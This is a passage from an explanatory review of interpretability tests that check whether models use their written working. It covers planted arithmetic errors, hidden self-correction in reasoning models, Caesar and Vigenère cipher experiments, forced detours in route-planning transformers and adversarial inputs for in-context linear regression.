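An exact match is strong evidence that the model used the altered number, because a random slip would rarely produce 323. The "direct recall" category is less informative because it includes both answers of 322 and unrelated errors such as 333, which a model might make while trying to add the altered numbers.

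The larger model was more accurate but followed the altered numbers less often. Hong and colleagues conclude that a larger model's written steps do not automatically reflect how it gets its answer. The larger model may instead have been better at noticing the planted errors. The test cannot distinguish these explanations, because both lead to 322.

The researchers also trained models to make their written working match their internal computation. They rewarded a model when the two agreed, using a probe trained on the results of the corruption test to estimate whether the model was using its working. On problems where the agreement improved, replacing the partial products with wrong values changed the output in 29 percent of cases before training and 72 percent after. Part of that increase may come from selecting the problems that had improved, and the change across the whole test set was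 smaller. The models also became more accurate at multiplication, so relying more on the written steps seems to have helped them.

### Was the false step ignored or repaired?

A model that answers 322 when the working contains 93 may have multiplied 23 by 14 directly, without using the working. Or it may have processed the line "93 (4 × 23)" and corrected 93 to 92 without writing the correction down. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the working.

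A tester can separate these cases by deleting the question and leaving the working, including "(4 × 23)" and "(10 × 23)". A model that works only from the question has nothing to calculate with, but one that checks the working can still recover 322. The tester can also vary how obvious the mistake is. A model that ignores the working should answer 322 equally often whether the false number is 93 or 920, whereas the size of the mistake may make a difference to a model that checks it.

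Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, tried the first of these tests on school word problems. They studied three versions of DeepSeek-R1 and one of Qwen3, all of which write a long passage of reasoning before a separate final answer. GPT-5 wrote the beginning of the reasoning for each problem and stopped after one arithmetic mistake. The tested model then continued the reasoning and gave its answer.

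In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted reasoning contained the error 3 + 4 = 6, and the largest DeepSeek model continued from it and wrongly concluded that she earns $20. But its final answer used 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct amount, $18.

The researchers call this hidden self-correction. The table shows how often the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right:

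| Model | Original problems | Question removed | Rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B | 55.1% | 41.4% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B | 77.4% | 62.0% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 74.0% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 12.1% | 48.7% |

The rewritten problems had new numbers and settings, so the models can't have been relying on memorised answers. Qwen3-4B's figure on the original problems is low partly because it corrected the mistake openly, within its reasoning, in 42.7 percent of cases, compared with fewer than 6 percent for the DeepSeek models.

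The models could recover using the reasoning alone when the question was removed, so recovery doesn't always depend on going back to the question. In the paper's example of this test, the reasoning still contains the numbers of eggs and the price. The results don't show which method the models use when the question is present.

Recovery also doesn't show that models notice the mistake. A model might routinely copy the 16, 3, 4 and $2 from the reasoning and redo the calculation. Researchers could test this by checking how often the final answer repeats the whole calculation after correct reasoning. If it usually does, no mechanism for detecting errors is needed to explain the recovery.

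Phan and colleagues report silent recovery in at most 1.9 percent of ordinary runs, which contain no planted mistakes. They take this as a sign that the correction mechanism is seldom active in those runs. The rate could also be low because most ordinary reasoning is correct and leaves nothing to recover from, and because a model that makes its own mistake may well repeat it when it redoes the calculation.

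Changing the models' internal activity gives better evidence of error detection. The researchers calculated the average difference between the activity in runs with silent recovery and in ordinary correct runs. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's activity while it worked raised its accuracy after planted mistakes from 77 percent to nearly 90, and subtracting it lowered the accuracy to just over 50. Adding it also made all four models better at finding mistakes in written solutions when asked to look for them. Redoing every calculation would not obviously explain that improvement.

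### Correct answers after invalid working

Even when no one has planted a mistake, a model can give a correct answer after steps that don't lead to it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on iGSM, a set of computer-generated school mathematics problems. A typical problem defines quantities in terms of one another, such as the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, and asks for one of them. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 23. Because a program generates the problems, it can check whether each step of a solution uses the right quantities.

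The researchers trained small language models on problems with up to 15 operations, always with correct working, and then tested them on longer ones:

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid working |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The last column is a share of the correct answers. At 23 operations, about half of the invalid solutions had the right format and correct arithmetic but used a quantity the problem did not call for. In one of the paper's examples, two quantities both equal 21, so a step that uses the wrong one still gives the right result. A tester can reduce such coincidences by choosing numbers that give every quantity a different value.

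In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained models on intermediate steps from unrelated problems. These models never produced valid steps, yet answered 82 percent of problems within the training range correctly. A model trained to give only the answer scored 88 percent, so the unrelated steps did not help, and the answers must have come directly from the question. This direct method worked mainly on short problems. Accuracy fell to 20 percent at 15 operations and about 17 percent beyond that, close to the 15 percent a model would score by always answering 0.

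A model's written working can also help it reach the right answer when the working is invalid. The researchers scrambled the words and symbols in the first 30 percent of the sentences in each training solution. Models trained on these solutions never wrote a valid solution either, but they got 75 percent of 15-operation problems right, compared with 25 percent for the model that wrote only answers. So a model may be using its working even when a person can't follow it.

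The paper also reports a test with distinguishing inputs. The paper that introduced iGSM had reported that models leave out quantities the question does not need, and presented this as evidence of planning. But the training questions always ask for the final quantity in a chain of calculations, so a model could produce this result either by selecting what the question needs or by calculating towards the end of the chain. Asking about an earlier quantity distinguishes the two methods, because only the second continues past it.

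With the original questions, 0.4 percent of correct solutions to 20-operation problems included an unnecessary quantity. When the question asked for another quantity, the figure rose to 3.7 percent, and in a set of problems with more irrelevant information it rose from 1.3 to 9.6 percent. Most of the extra quantities belonged to the original chain, so the models had some tendency to calculate towards its end. But more than 90 percent of the correct solutions still contained nothing unnecessary, which would have been impossible if the models always followed the original chain.

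### Changing a carry in the text or inside the network

A tester can also try to change the value inside the network that corresponds to a written step, instead of changing the written step itself. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared the two approaches on addition, using Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. It mainly compared an early version of the model, trained on example answers, with the final version, which had also gone through reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct results).

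Dalton first trained linear probes to read the carry into each column from the model's internal activity. At the end of the question, the probes were right 71 percent of the time for the early version and 74 percent for the final one. Always guessing the more common value would have scored 57 percent. Two-thirds of the way through the written working, the probes scored 57 and 61 percent, little or no better than guessing, possibly because the model no longer needs to keep a carry internally once the carry is in the text.

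To test whether the model used the carry information the probes had found, Dalton shifted the model's internal activity in the direction the probes associated with the opposite carry. In each test problem, reversing a carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. The shift made the model no more likely to give the altered answer than shifts of the same size in random directions did.

Two more elaborate methods also failed. The first learned which part of the internal activity to exchange between two problems with opposite carries. It produced the predicted answer in 1.6 percent of cases for the early version and 12.5 percent for the final one. The second copied the activity for eight consecutive tokens from one problem to another, and did not produce the predicted answer in any of 64 pairs. The model may still use carries, because the information could be spread across more tokens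 and layers than these methods changed.

Changing the text had a much stronger effect. Dalton chose ten problems that both versions could solve without written working, but for which the early version had written working that ended in a wrong answer. He gave each version the complete faulty working and let it finish. The early version gave the same wrong answer all ten times, and the final version did so seven times. Phan and colleagues found that models often recovered, but their models wrote a separate answer after the reasoning, while Dalton's test used mistakes that the early version had made itself. Ten problems are too few to show that the final version is better at recovering.

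Dalton also prevented the model from using particular sentences in its working. Blocking the sentence that added a carry to a column disrupted that digit of the answer no more than blocking a random sentence. In the final version, blocking both that sentence and the one before it disrupted the digit more than blocking a random pair. The earlier sentence often stated the carry, so the model could probably get it from there. The same problem can affect planted mistakes. If the correct value appears elsewhere in the working, the tester needs to change every copy, or the model may recover without calculating anything.

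### Forced detours

An altered step can be unusual but still correct. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each network received a starting point and a destination and wrote the route one turn at a time. To test a network, the researchers sometimes replaced its chosen turn with another legal one. A program with an accurate map would still always reach the destination, because it could replan from wherever the detour led.

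Before each test, the researchers fixed the probability of a detour at each turn. When they chose the detours at random from the legal turns, the networks completed this percentage of rides:

| Routes used in training | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes with some variation | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random routes | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

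With a 1 percent chance of a detour at every turn, a 40-turn ride has a 33 percent chance of at least one. If the rides were about that long, the fall from 99 to 69 percent means that the network trained on shortest routes failed on roughly nine out of ten rides with a detour. Its high score on ordinary rides therefore did not come from a procedure that could find a way to the destination from any intersection.

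Vafa and colleagues attribute these failures to an incoherent internal map. They found that networks that handled detours badly also did badly on more direct tests of the map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes one of these tests, which resembles Moore's separating sequences. The tester takes two partial routes and a continuation that is legal after only one. A network with an accurate map should treat the continuation as possible only after that route.

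A network with an accurate map could also fail after a detour because it cannot plan a route from an unfamiliar place. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) addresses this by choosing starting points and destinations that do not require longer planning than the training routes did, so errors on those rides are more likely to come from the map.

Another possible cause is that the network loses track of its position. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a harsher test. At each intersection, there was a 75 percent chance of forcing the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability, provided that the destination remained within reach. The network completed 63.6 percent of 10,000 rides, made an illegal turn on 25.6 percent and stopped in the wrong place on the rest. A single forced turn did not immediately disrupt the network's internal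 record of its position, but repeated detours led it to distant places by unlikely routes, where that record became weaker. Correcting the record helped the network recover. An illegal turn therefore does not necessarily mean that the network's map is wrong, because the turn might have been legal at the intersection where the record placed the taxi.

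## Ciphers: separating decoding from guessing likely text

When a model makes a mistake in its working but still gives the right answer, it may have corrected the mistake, or it may have guessed the most likely answer. These explanations are hard to tell apart in most tasks because the right answer is also a likely one. Ciphers let a tester separate them because a coded message can stand for any string of letters, including nonsense, so the tester can vary how likely the right answer is without changing the decoding procedure.

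The experiments use three main kinds of cipher:

- A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places forward in the alphabet, continuing from z to a. If the letters have the numbers 0 to 25, a shift of *k* turns letter *m* into (*m* + *k*) mod 26, the remainder after division by 26. A shift of 13 turns "stay here" into "fgnl urer".
- A substitution cipher gives each letter a fixed replacement, in any arrangement of the alphabet. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, arrangements.
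- A Vigenère cipher uses a keyword to vary the shift. The keyword "cab" stands for shifts of 2, 0 and 1, which repeat throughout the message. It turns "stay here" into "utba hfte", in which the two e's have become different letters.

All 25 shifts require the same procedure, but some appear far more often than others in the text used to train language models. Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and explanations of ciphers often use a shift of 1. A tester can therefore vary how familiar the task is without changing how difficult it is.

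### A deliberate misspelling

Suppose a language model correctly decodes "fgnl urer" as "stay here". It may be decoding each letter, or using the coded text as a rough clue to a likely phrase. It may also have memorised the letter pairs for a shift of 13 and have no method for other shifts. Misspelling "here" as "hrre" and changing the shift distinguishes the three candidates:

| Coded text | Shift | Decode each letter | Guess likely text | Always use the pairs for 13 |
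|---|---|---|---|---|
| fgnl urer | 13 | stay here | stay here | stay here |
| fgnl ueer | 13 | stay hrre | stay here | stay hrre |
| efmk tddq | 12 | stay hrre | stay here | rszx gqqd |

A model that answers "stay here" to "fgnl ueer", which decodes to "stay hrre", might still have decoded every letter and then corrected an apparent typo. A suitable control is to ask it to copy "stay hrre" without any cipher. If it changes the spelling there too, its answer to the coded version provides little evidence about how well it decodes.

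A preference for likely text can also override decoding that is mostly sound. For a coded text *c* and a possible message *m*, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(*m* | *c*) ∝ *P*(*c* | *m*) × *P*(*m*)

Suppose a model decodes imperfectly, so that the coded letters favour "stay hrre" over "stay here" by 1,000 to 1. If "stay here" is a million times more common in ordinary text, the combined odds favour "stay here" by 1,000 to 1, and the model will probably give that wrong answer. An exact decoder would not, because *P*(*c* | *m*) is 0 when *c* is "fgnl ueer" and *m* is "stay here". Failing the misspelling test is therefore evidence against exact decoding, but the model may still be extracting a lot of information from the code.

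### Common shifts and likely sentences

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used this reasoning to predict where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would fail. They told the models the shift, showed them one example and asked them to decode each message without writing out the steps. The messages were 100 ordinary sentences from a news site.

GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of the sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50 percent with a shift of 13 and under 3 percent with every other shift. GPT-3.5 scored 21 percent with a shift of 13 and zero with the rest. A general procedure for shifting letters would not easily explain why 2 was so much harder than 1 and 3. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common in a large collection of web text. But frequency doesn't fully explain the scores, because 13 was by far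 the most common of the three and GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3.

The researchers then kept the shift at 13 and made the messages less likely. They replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, and in another set they also shuffled the words. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51 percent on the ordinary sentences to 13 percent on the shuffled ones. One wrong word makes a whole sentence wrong, so accuracy per word fell less. If a sentence has ten words and errors are independent, these scores correspond to about 93 and 82 percent of words correct.

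A comparison of encoding and decoding in the same paper supports the same conclusion. With a shift of 13, the two are the same operation, because two shifts of 13 bring each letter back to where it started, so a letter-by-letter procedure should work equally well in both directions. GPT-4 got 51 percent of ordinary sentences right when the output was English, but only 21 percent when the output was coded text.

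McCoy and colleagues also ran a version of the misspelling test with real words. They replaced one word in each sentence with a similar one that was grammatical but unlikely, as in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own", and both models gave the likelier sentence more often than the correct one. Using real words makes it less plausible that a model is deliberately correcting a typing error, though "owl" could still look like a typo for "own".

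The wrong answers differed between shifts. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's answers were on average 3.4 single-character changes away from the correct sentence, so it was clearly using the code. With a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and one answer was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. With a shift of 2, words from the instructions sometimes appeared in the answer, as when "decision" became "decryption".

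### Counting forwards and backwards

Writing out the steps improves these scores and gives a tester more to examine. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024), GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decoded seven-letter strings one letter at a time and then wrote out the whole word. Some strings were real words, such as "mariner", and others were nonsense, such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 averaged 32 percent accuracy across the 25 shifts, but scored almost zero at most shifts when it didn't write out the steps.

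Before looking at the results, the researchers set out the pattern each candidate would produce. Exact decoding would give perfect scores everywhere. Memorisation would give a peak at a shift of 13, and reliance on likely text would give better scores on real words. Noisy step-by-step decoding, in which each move through the alphabet can go wrong, would give lower scores for shifts that need more moves.

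The last prediction depends on the direction of counting. To undo a shift of 25, a model can count back 25 letters or forward one. If it always counts back, a shift of *k* takes *k* moves per letter. If it takes the shorter way round, it needs the smaller of *k* and 26 − *k*. Suppose each move fails 1 percent of the time and any failure spoils the word. The chance of decoding seven letters correctly is then 0.99 to the power of the total number of moves:

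| Shift | Always count back | Take the shorter way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 81% |
| 12 | 43% | 43% |
| 13 | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 24% | 66% |
| 25 | 17% | 93% |

All three models showed a mixture of the predicted patterns. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew towards 12, peaked at 13, and rose again between 20 and 25, which is evidence against a procedure that only counts backwards. The peak at 13 fits memorisation, since a model that counts in the shorter direction would need the most steps at that shift. The models also scored much higher on real words than on nonsense. In a statistical analysis of GPT-4's answers, each of these factors had a separate effect.

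The recovery at large shifts does not prove that the models count. A model would produce the same curve if it recalled which letters are near each other in the alphabet, and recalled more distant pairs less reliably.

The wrong letters provide further evidence. With a shift of 20, the letter s becomes m. Counting back 20 or forward 6 from m recovers s, and miscounting by one would give r or t. Prabhakar and colleagues found that at shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4's errors were concentrated on the letter reached by counting the right distance in the wrong direction. From m, counting back 6 instead of forward 6 gives g. They conclude that the model sometimes mixes up the two ways of decoding. However, encoding m again instead of decoding it also gives g, so these errors alone do not show that the model was using the shorter, forward count.

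GPT-4 was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so its difficulty was not with the arithmetic of shifting.

### Where the right answers came from

The written letters and the final word did not always match. If the working produced S, T, A, Z, the model might still answer "STAY". Prabhakar and colleagues compared the two for 100 likely and 100 unlikely words at shifts of 4 and 13:

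| Words | Shift | Working wrong, but answer right | Working right, but answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 4 | 34 of 74 | 7 of 26 |
| Likely | 13 | 55 of 84 | 1 of 16 |
| Unlikely | 4 | 1 of 79 | 14 of 21 |
| Unlikely | 13 | 19 of 84 | 9 of 16 |

At a shift of 4, GPT-4 recovered from nearly half of its mistakes when the right answer was a likely word, and from almost none when the right answer was nonsense. It also turned two-thirds of the nonsense words it had decoded correctly into wrong answers. Most of its recoveries at this shift were therefore probably guesses at a likely word. The silent recoveries in school word problems could be tested similarly by comparing problems with ordinary and surprising answers.

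A preference for likely text cannot produce a nonsense word like "xcbrouw", yet at a shift of 13 the model recovered 19 nonsense words after mistakes in its working. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it has a second, memorised route straight from the coded text to the answer. The table also supports this. For likely words, the working was correct less often at 13 than at 4 (16 words against 26), but the final answer was correct more often (70 against 53). The peak in accuracy at 13 came from the final step, so a tester who looked only at the letters in the working would have missed it.

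GPT-4's accuracy still depended on writing out the letters. When the researchers told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell to about what it had been when it showed no working. This counts against the idea that the model decodes silently, without using the letters it writes.

### Reasoning models and historical ciphers

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained to write long hidden reasoning before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on a preview version of o1. The preview version decoded 92 percent of the most likely messages and 47 percent of the least likely. On likely messages it did about as well with a shift of 12 as with 13, so it was not limited to memorised shifts, but a gap between the two shifts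 reappeared on less likely messages.

The model also used far more hidden reasoning tokens for a shift of 12 than for a shift of 13, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. Token counts can therefore reveal a difference between two tasks when accuracy is too high on both to show one, but they do not identify the procedure the model used.

Later models reduced the errors further. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested several models on Prabhakar and colleagues' task at all 25 shifts. With a simple prompt, Llama 3.1 405B scored 44.2 percent, GPT-4o 79.5 percent and the reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest setting, 98.4 percent. o3-mini's score rules out a procedure that works only for common shifts. But the test used only strings from the most likely group, so a model that decoded most of the letters and guessed the rest could also have done well.

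Models did worse when they had to work out the cipher themselves. In *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a model saw three messages with their coded versions and then had to decode a new one exactly. A version of o1 decoded 60 percent of messages encoded with a shift of 13 and 79 percent of those encoded with Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, although the benchmark rates Atbash as harder. It decoded only 7 percent with the Vigenère cipher. We cannot tell from an exact-match score on messages averaging 134 characters whether a model that failed found the wrong rule or made a mistake in applying the right one.

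*Rashid* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on unknown substitution ciphers in several languages. The model could not decode them, and it consistently guessed that enciphered Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French were English. It apparently chose the most likely language instead of using evidence in the enciphered text.

By late 2026, general-purpose models were solving ciphers that people had failed to break for centuries. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church, using GPT-6 Astra, took six hours to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), he gave the model one blurry scan, and it transcribed the symbols and broke the code.

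Feats like this show great skill, but they don't separate decoding from guessing likely text, because a codebreaker without the key has to do both. Codebreakers judge a proposed key mainly by whether it turns the code into sensible language. The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, attributes another such success, on a 370-year-old cipher, to AI's strength in tasks that involve a lot of searching and testing. A reader replied with a link to a claimed refutation. Sensible text is weak evidence when the message is short. Shen and Smith (2025) note in *ALICE* that an English message of fewer than about 30 characters in a substitution cipher has no unique solution.

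To test whether a current model decodes exactly, a tester could give it the key and a new message containing deliberate misspellings. The tester would also have to stop the model from running code. A model that wrote and ran a short decoding program would pass every test in this section so far, but the results would reflect the program rather than the model's own way of decoding.

A model may also use clues from the context around a coded text. *ACTS* (2026) asks whether models that identify cipher types analyse the bytes or rely on context, and notes that earlier benchmarks did not present raw coded text without a filename.

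### An Enigma network

Small networks trained only on ciphers make it easier to control what a model could have memorised. In *Learning the Enigma with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Greydanus (2018) trained LSTMs to decode messages given the key. The LSTMs learned the Vigenère cipher, a variant called Autokey that extends the keyword with the message itself, and a simplified version of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Enigma's wheels turn as the operator types, so the substitution keeps changing.

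All the training messages were random letters. Greydanus chose them because a network trained on English could have improved by learning common letter combinations. With random letters, guessing likely text cannot explain the network's improvement.

The network could still have memorised a table of answers. The Enigma key was three letters that set the wheels' starting positions, so there were 17,576 possible keys. A table covering each key, each of the 14 positions in a message and each of the 26 letters would need about 6.4 million entries. The network had over 30 million adjustable weights, and each key appeared hundreds of times in training. Greydanus therefore withheld one key, the word "KEY", from training and tested the network on 20 messages that used it. The network passed, as did the networks for the other two ciphers.

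This rules out a separate table for every key, but not a table for every position of the wheels. After one letter, a machine that started at "KEY" has moved to the next setting, which was a starting setting in the training data. From the second letter on, the network could reuse substitutions it had already learned, if it had also learned how the wheels move. A stricter test would withhold a whole block of wheel positions, including when they occur in the middle of messages.

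Longer messages provide a further check, because the networks had trained on sequences of 20 characters, six for the key and 14 for the message. The Vigenère and Autokey networks still worked on messages of over 100 characters, which a table with a separate entry for each position could not do. The Enigma network did less well. Greydanus noticed that the networks' memory values kept growing as they processed a message, and thinks this probably explains the errors on very long messages. If so, the errors do not show that the networks had learned the wrong rule.

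One memory unit in the Vigenère network became negative once every three letters when the keyword had three letters, and once every four when it had four. Greydanus suggests that the unit tracks the position in the keyword, which the correct procedure requires.

### Working out the key from examples

*Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) adapts an experiment in which transformers learn a regression rule from examples in the prompt. Each prompt alternated coded letters with the correct plain letters, and the network had to supply the next plain letter without being given the key. Every training prompt used a new random key.

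For substitution ciphers, the researchers compared the transformer with two simple programs. One records the letter pairs it has seen and leaves a blank for any new letter. The other fills those blanks with the most common unused English letters. The transformer did slightly better than both. When the researchers replaced English with random letters, the transformer's performance stayed close to that of the two programs, and they concluded that it had learned a general method of decryption.

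Success on random letters shows that the network can manage without English letter frequencies, but a lookup table of the pairs in the prompt would succeed too. Once a coded letter has appeared, it can be decoded by copying its partner. After 50 random pairs, the next letter has already appeared 86 percent of the time, and after 100 pairs, 98 percent. The transformer needed more examples with random letters than with English, but a lookup table would also learn more slowly at first on random letters, because common English letters recur sooner.

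A better distinguishing input would show 25 of the 26 letters with their partners and ask for the partner of the last. A lookup table has no entry for that letter, but a network that has learned that each letter has exactly one partner can find the answer by elimination.

In the Vigenère experiments, Korrapati and colleagues trained one transformer only on keys of 32 letters. It was perfect once it had seen 32 pairs, when every shift in the key had appeared. With fewer pairs, it did better than the simple programs on English but not on random letters, so its early advantage had depended on letter frequencies.

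They then tested keys of other lengths. Two candidates explain the network's success on 32-letter keys. It may find where the key starts to repeat, or it may always reuse the shift from 32 letters earlier:

| Key length | Find the repeat | Reuse the shift from 32 letters earlier | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | succeeds | succeeds after 32 pairs | succeeds after 32 pairs |
| 16 | can succeed before 32 pairs | succeeds after 32 pairs | succeeds after 32 pairs |
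| 20 | succeeds | stays near chance | stays near chance |

After 32 letters, a 16-letter key has repeated exactly twice, so the fixed rule finds the right shift, but with a 20-letter key it finds the wrong one. The transformer matched the fixed rule in both cases. If the transformer uses this rule, it should also succeed with an 8-letter key, but again only after 32 pairs. The researchers did not test this.

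Training on varied keys only partly solved the problem. A transformer trained on keys of 4 to 32 letters levelled off at about 70 percent accuracy, even with 1,535 pairs. A program that tried every possible key length reached perfect accuracy after 32 pairs.

### Cryptograms without a key or examples

ALICE, a transformer built by Shen and Smith, solves cryptograms, newspaper puzzles in which a substitution cipher hides a sentence but leaves the spaces and punctuation in place. It receives only the coded text, with no key or examples, so it can rely only on knowledge of likely English. ALICE may have learned a general method, but the main rival explanation is that it memorised the training ciphers.

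To test for memorisation, Shen and Smith varied the number of ciphers in training while keeping the total amount of training the same. Networks trained on up to 1,000 different ciphers did not reliably solve new ones. The network trained on 1,500 did, although these make up only about 4 in 10²⁴ of the possible ciphers. The test ciphers were not in its training data, so it must have learned some method that carries over to new ones.

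ALICE's mistakes help narrow down its method. In one puzzle, the standard version decoded two different coded letters as u. A procedure that searched only for valid keys would never do this. Shen and Smith built a second version that has to match each coded letter to a different plain letter. It was slightly less accurate, but its key could be read directly from the network.

To see how the solution develops through the network's 12 layers, Shen and Smith also applied the final decoding step to the output of each earlier layer and trained probes to recover the message from it. Early layers mostly got the overall letter frequencies right, while longer sequences of letters, and so whole words, emerged later. They compare this to the way people solve cryptograms.

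However, comparing letter frequencies in the probe's output and the message is a weak test of early decoding. An output with a typical English mix of letters could score well even with most letters in the wrong places. A message with unusual frequencies, such as one that never uses the letter e, would be a better test. If the early layers match common coded letters to common English ones, they should make predictable mistakes on this message, which later layers would have to correct.

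### Ciphers that cannot be reversed

A tester can also remove the rule and see how well the model still performs. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) did this in *ICL CIPHERS* with ordinary language tasks, such as deciding whether a product review is positive. The prompt contained worked examples followed by a new case, and the researchers replaced some of the words in both the examples and the new case.

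In the reversible version, the researchers gave each replaced word the same substitute every time, so "school" might always become "apple". In the irreversible version, they chose a new random substitute at each occurrence. This version has no mapping back to the original words to learn, so any remaining success must come from something else, such as the words left unchanged.

With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored as follows on two tasks in which guessing gives 50 percent:

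| Task | Irreversible | Reversible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 64.7% | 72.3% | 7.6 points |
| Film reviews | 58.3% | 63.1% | 4.8 points |

Most of the model's advantage over guessing remained when there was no cipher to solve, so the 72.3 percent score alone would overstate how well it solved the cipher. The 7.6-point difference between the two versions is the part that depended on consistent substitutes, and it grew to 10.1 points with 50 examples. Across four models and four tasks, scores were usually higher on the reversible version, though in a few cases the difference was zero or slightly negative. A much larger Llama model did better on both versions, but the gap stayed about the same.

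Fang and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of learning from the prompt, which need not involve decoding. If "today" always replaces "love", a model could learn that reviews containing "today" tend to be positive without connecting "today" with "love". This shortcut works only when the substitutions are consistent, so it would also produce a gap. The researchers deliberately chose examples that shared substituted words with the test case, which makes the shortcut easier to use.

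A task that requires identifying the original word would separate the two explanations. After showing the model the same reviews, the tester could ask it which word "today" stands for, or test it on a sentence where the meaning of "love" matters but the tone of the review does not.

The researchers also looked for signs of decoding inside the model. They converted its intermediate activity into predictions of the next word and compared the rank of each original word with that of its substitute. In the reversible version, the substitute came to rank higher than the original in the deeper layers as it appeared more often. In the irreversible version, neither ranked clearly higher. This is consistent with the model learning the cipher, but repetition alone could also raise a substitute's rank, since models tend to predict words that have already appeared in the prompt. Comparing the substitute's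 rank in places where the original word would fit with its rank elsewhere would help distinguish the two explanations.

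## Adversarial inputs computed from a candidate algorithm

When a tester can write a candidate algorithm as a formula, they can work backwards to find an input that makes the algorithm give a chosen wrong answer. This is a targeted attack on the candidate, and a network that runs the same algorithm should give the same wrong answer. The answer can be any number, so a match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

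Researchers have tried this on transformers that perform in-context linear regression, which means learning a linear rule from examples in the prompt. In a simple version, the rule multiplies the input by a hidden number. If that number is 2, the prompt might contain the pairs (1, 2) and (−1, −2), followed by a new input, 3, for which the network has to predict 6. The hidden number changes with every prompt, so the network cannot memorise it. In most experiments, each input is a list of 20 numbers, and the rule multiplies each one by its own hidden weight and adds up the results.

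### Two candidates and an attack

One candidate is a single step of gradient descent, the method that training programs use to adjust a network's weights. Here the network would carry out the step while it reads the prompt, with its own weights fixed. It starts from a guess of zero for the hidden number *w* and moves the guess in the direction that reduces the error. For *n* pairs and a step size of 1, the new guess is

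*w* = (Σ *xᵢyᵢ*) / *n*

The other candidate is ordinary least squares, which finds the *w* with the smallest total squared error:

*w* = (Σ *xᵢyᵢ*) / (Σ *xᵢ*²)

For lists of numbers, the division becomes a matrix inversion, *w* = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ*y*, where each row of X is one input. In both cases the prediction for a new input *q* is *wq*. The table shows what each candidate predicts for *q* = 3:

| Pairs in the prompt | One gradient step | Least squares |
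|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (−1, −2) | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 2) and (−4, −2) | 15 | 1.8 |
| (1, 2) and (−1, −8) | 15 | 15 |

The second and third prompts are out-of-specification because no single multiplier fits both pairs. Both are attacks on the gradient step with a target of 15.

To derive the third, suppose the tester may change only the output, or label, of one pair. Call that pair's input *x*, its new label *a*, the target *t*, and the sum of *xᵢyᵢ* over the other pairs *S*. The gradient step predicts *q*(*xa* + *S*)/*n*. Setting this equal to *t* and solving for *a* gives

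*a* = (*nt*/*q* − *S*) / *x*

With *n* = 2, *t* = 15, *q* = 3, *S* = 2 and *x* = −1, the new label is −8. Solving the same equation for the input instead, with the label kept at −2, gives −4, which is the second prompt. For lists of numbers, the products become dot products (multiply matching entries and add them up), and a matrix *W* that the network learns in training takes the place of the step size:

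*a* = (*nt* − Σ *yᵢ*(*xᵢ* · *Wq*)) / (*x* · *Wq*)

The sum again leaves out the altered pair. A solution exists unless *x* · *Wq* happens to be exactly zero.

The attack on the label does not separate the two candidates in this example. The inputs are 1 and −1, so Σ *xᵢ*² equals *n*, and both candidates output 15 whichever one they divide by. A tester therefore has to run the rival candidates on the attacked prompt too before treating a successful attack as evidence for one of them.

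### Earlier claims about these networks

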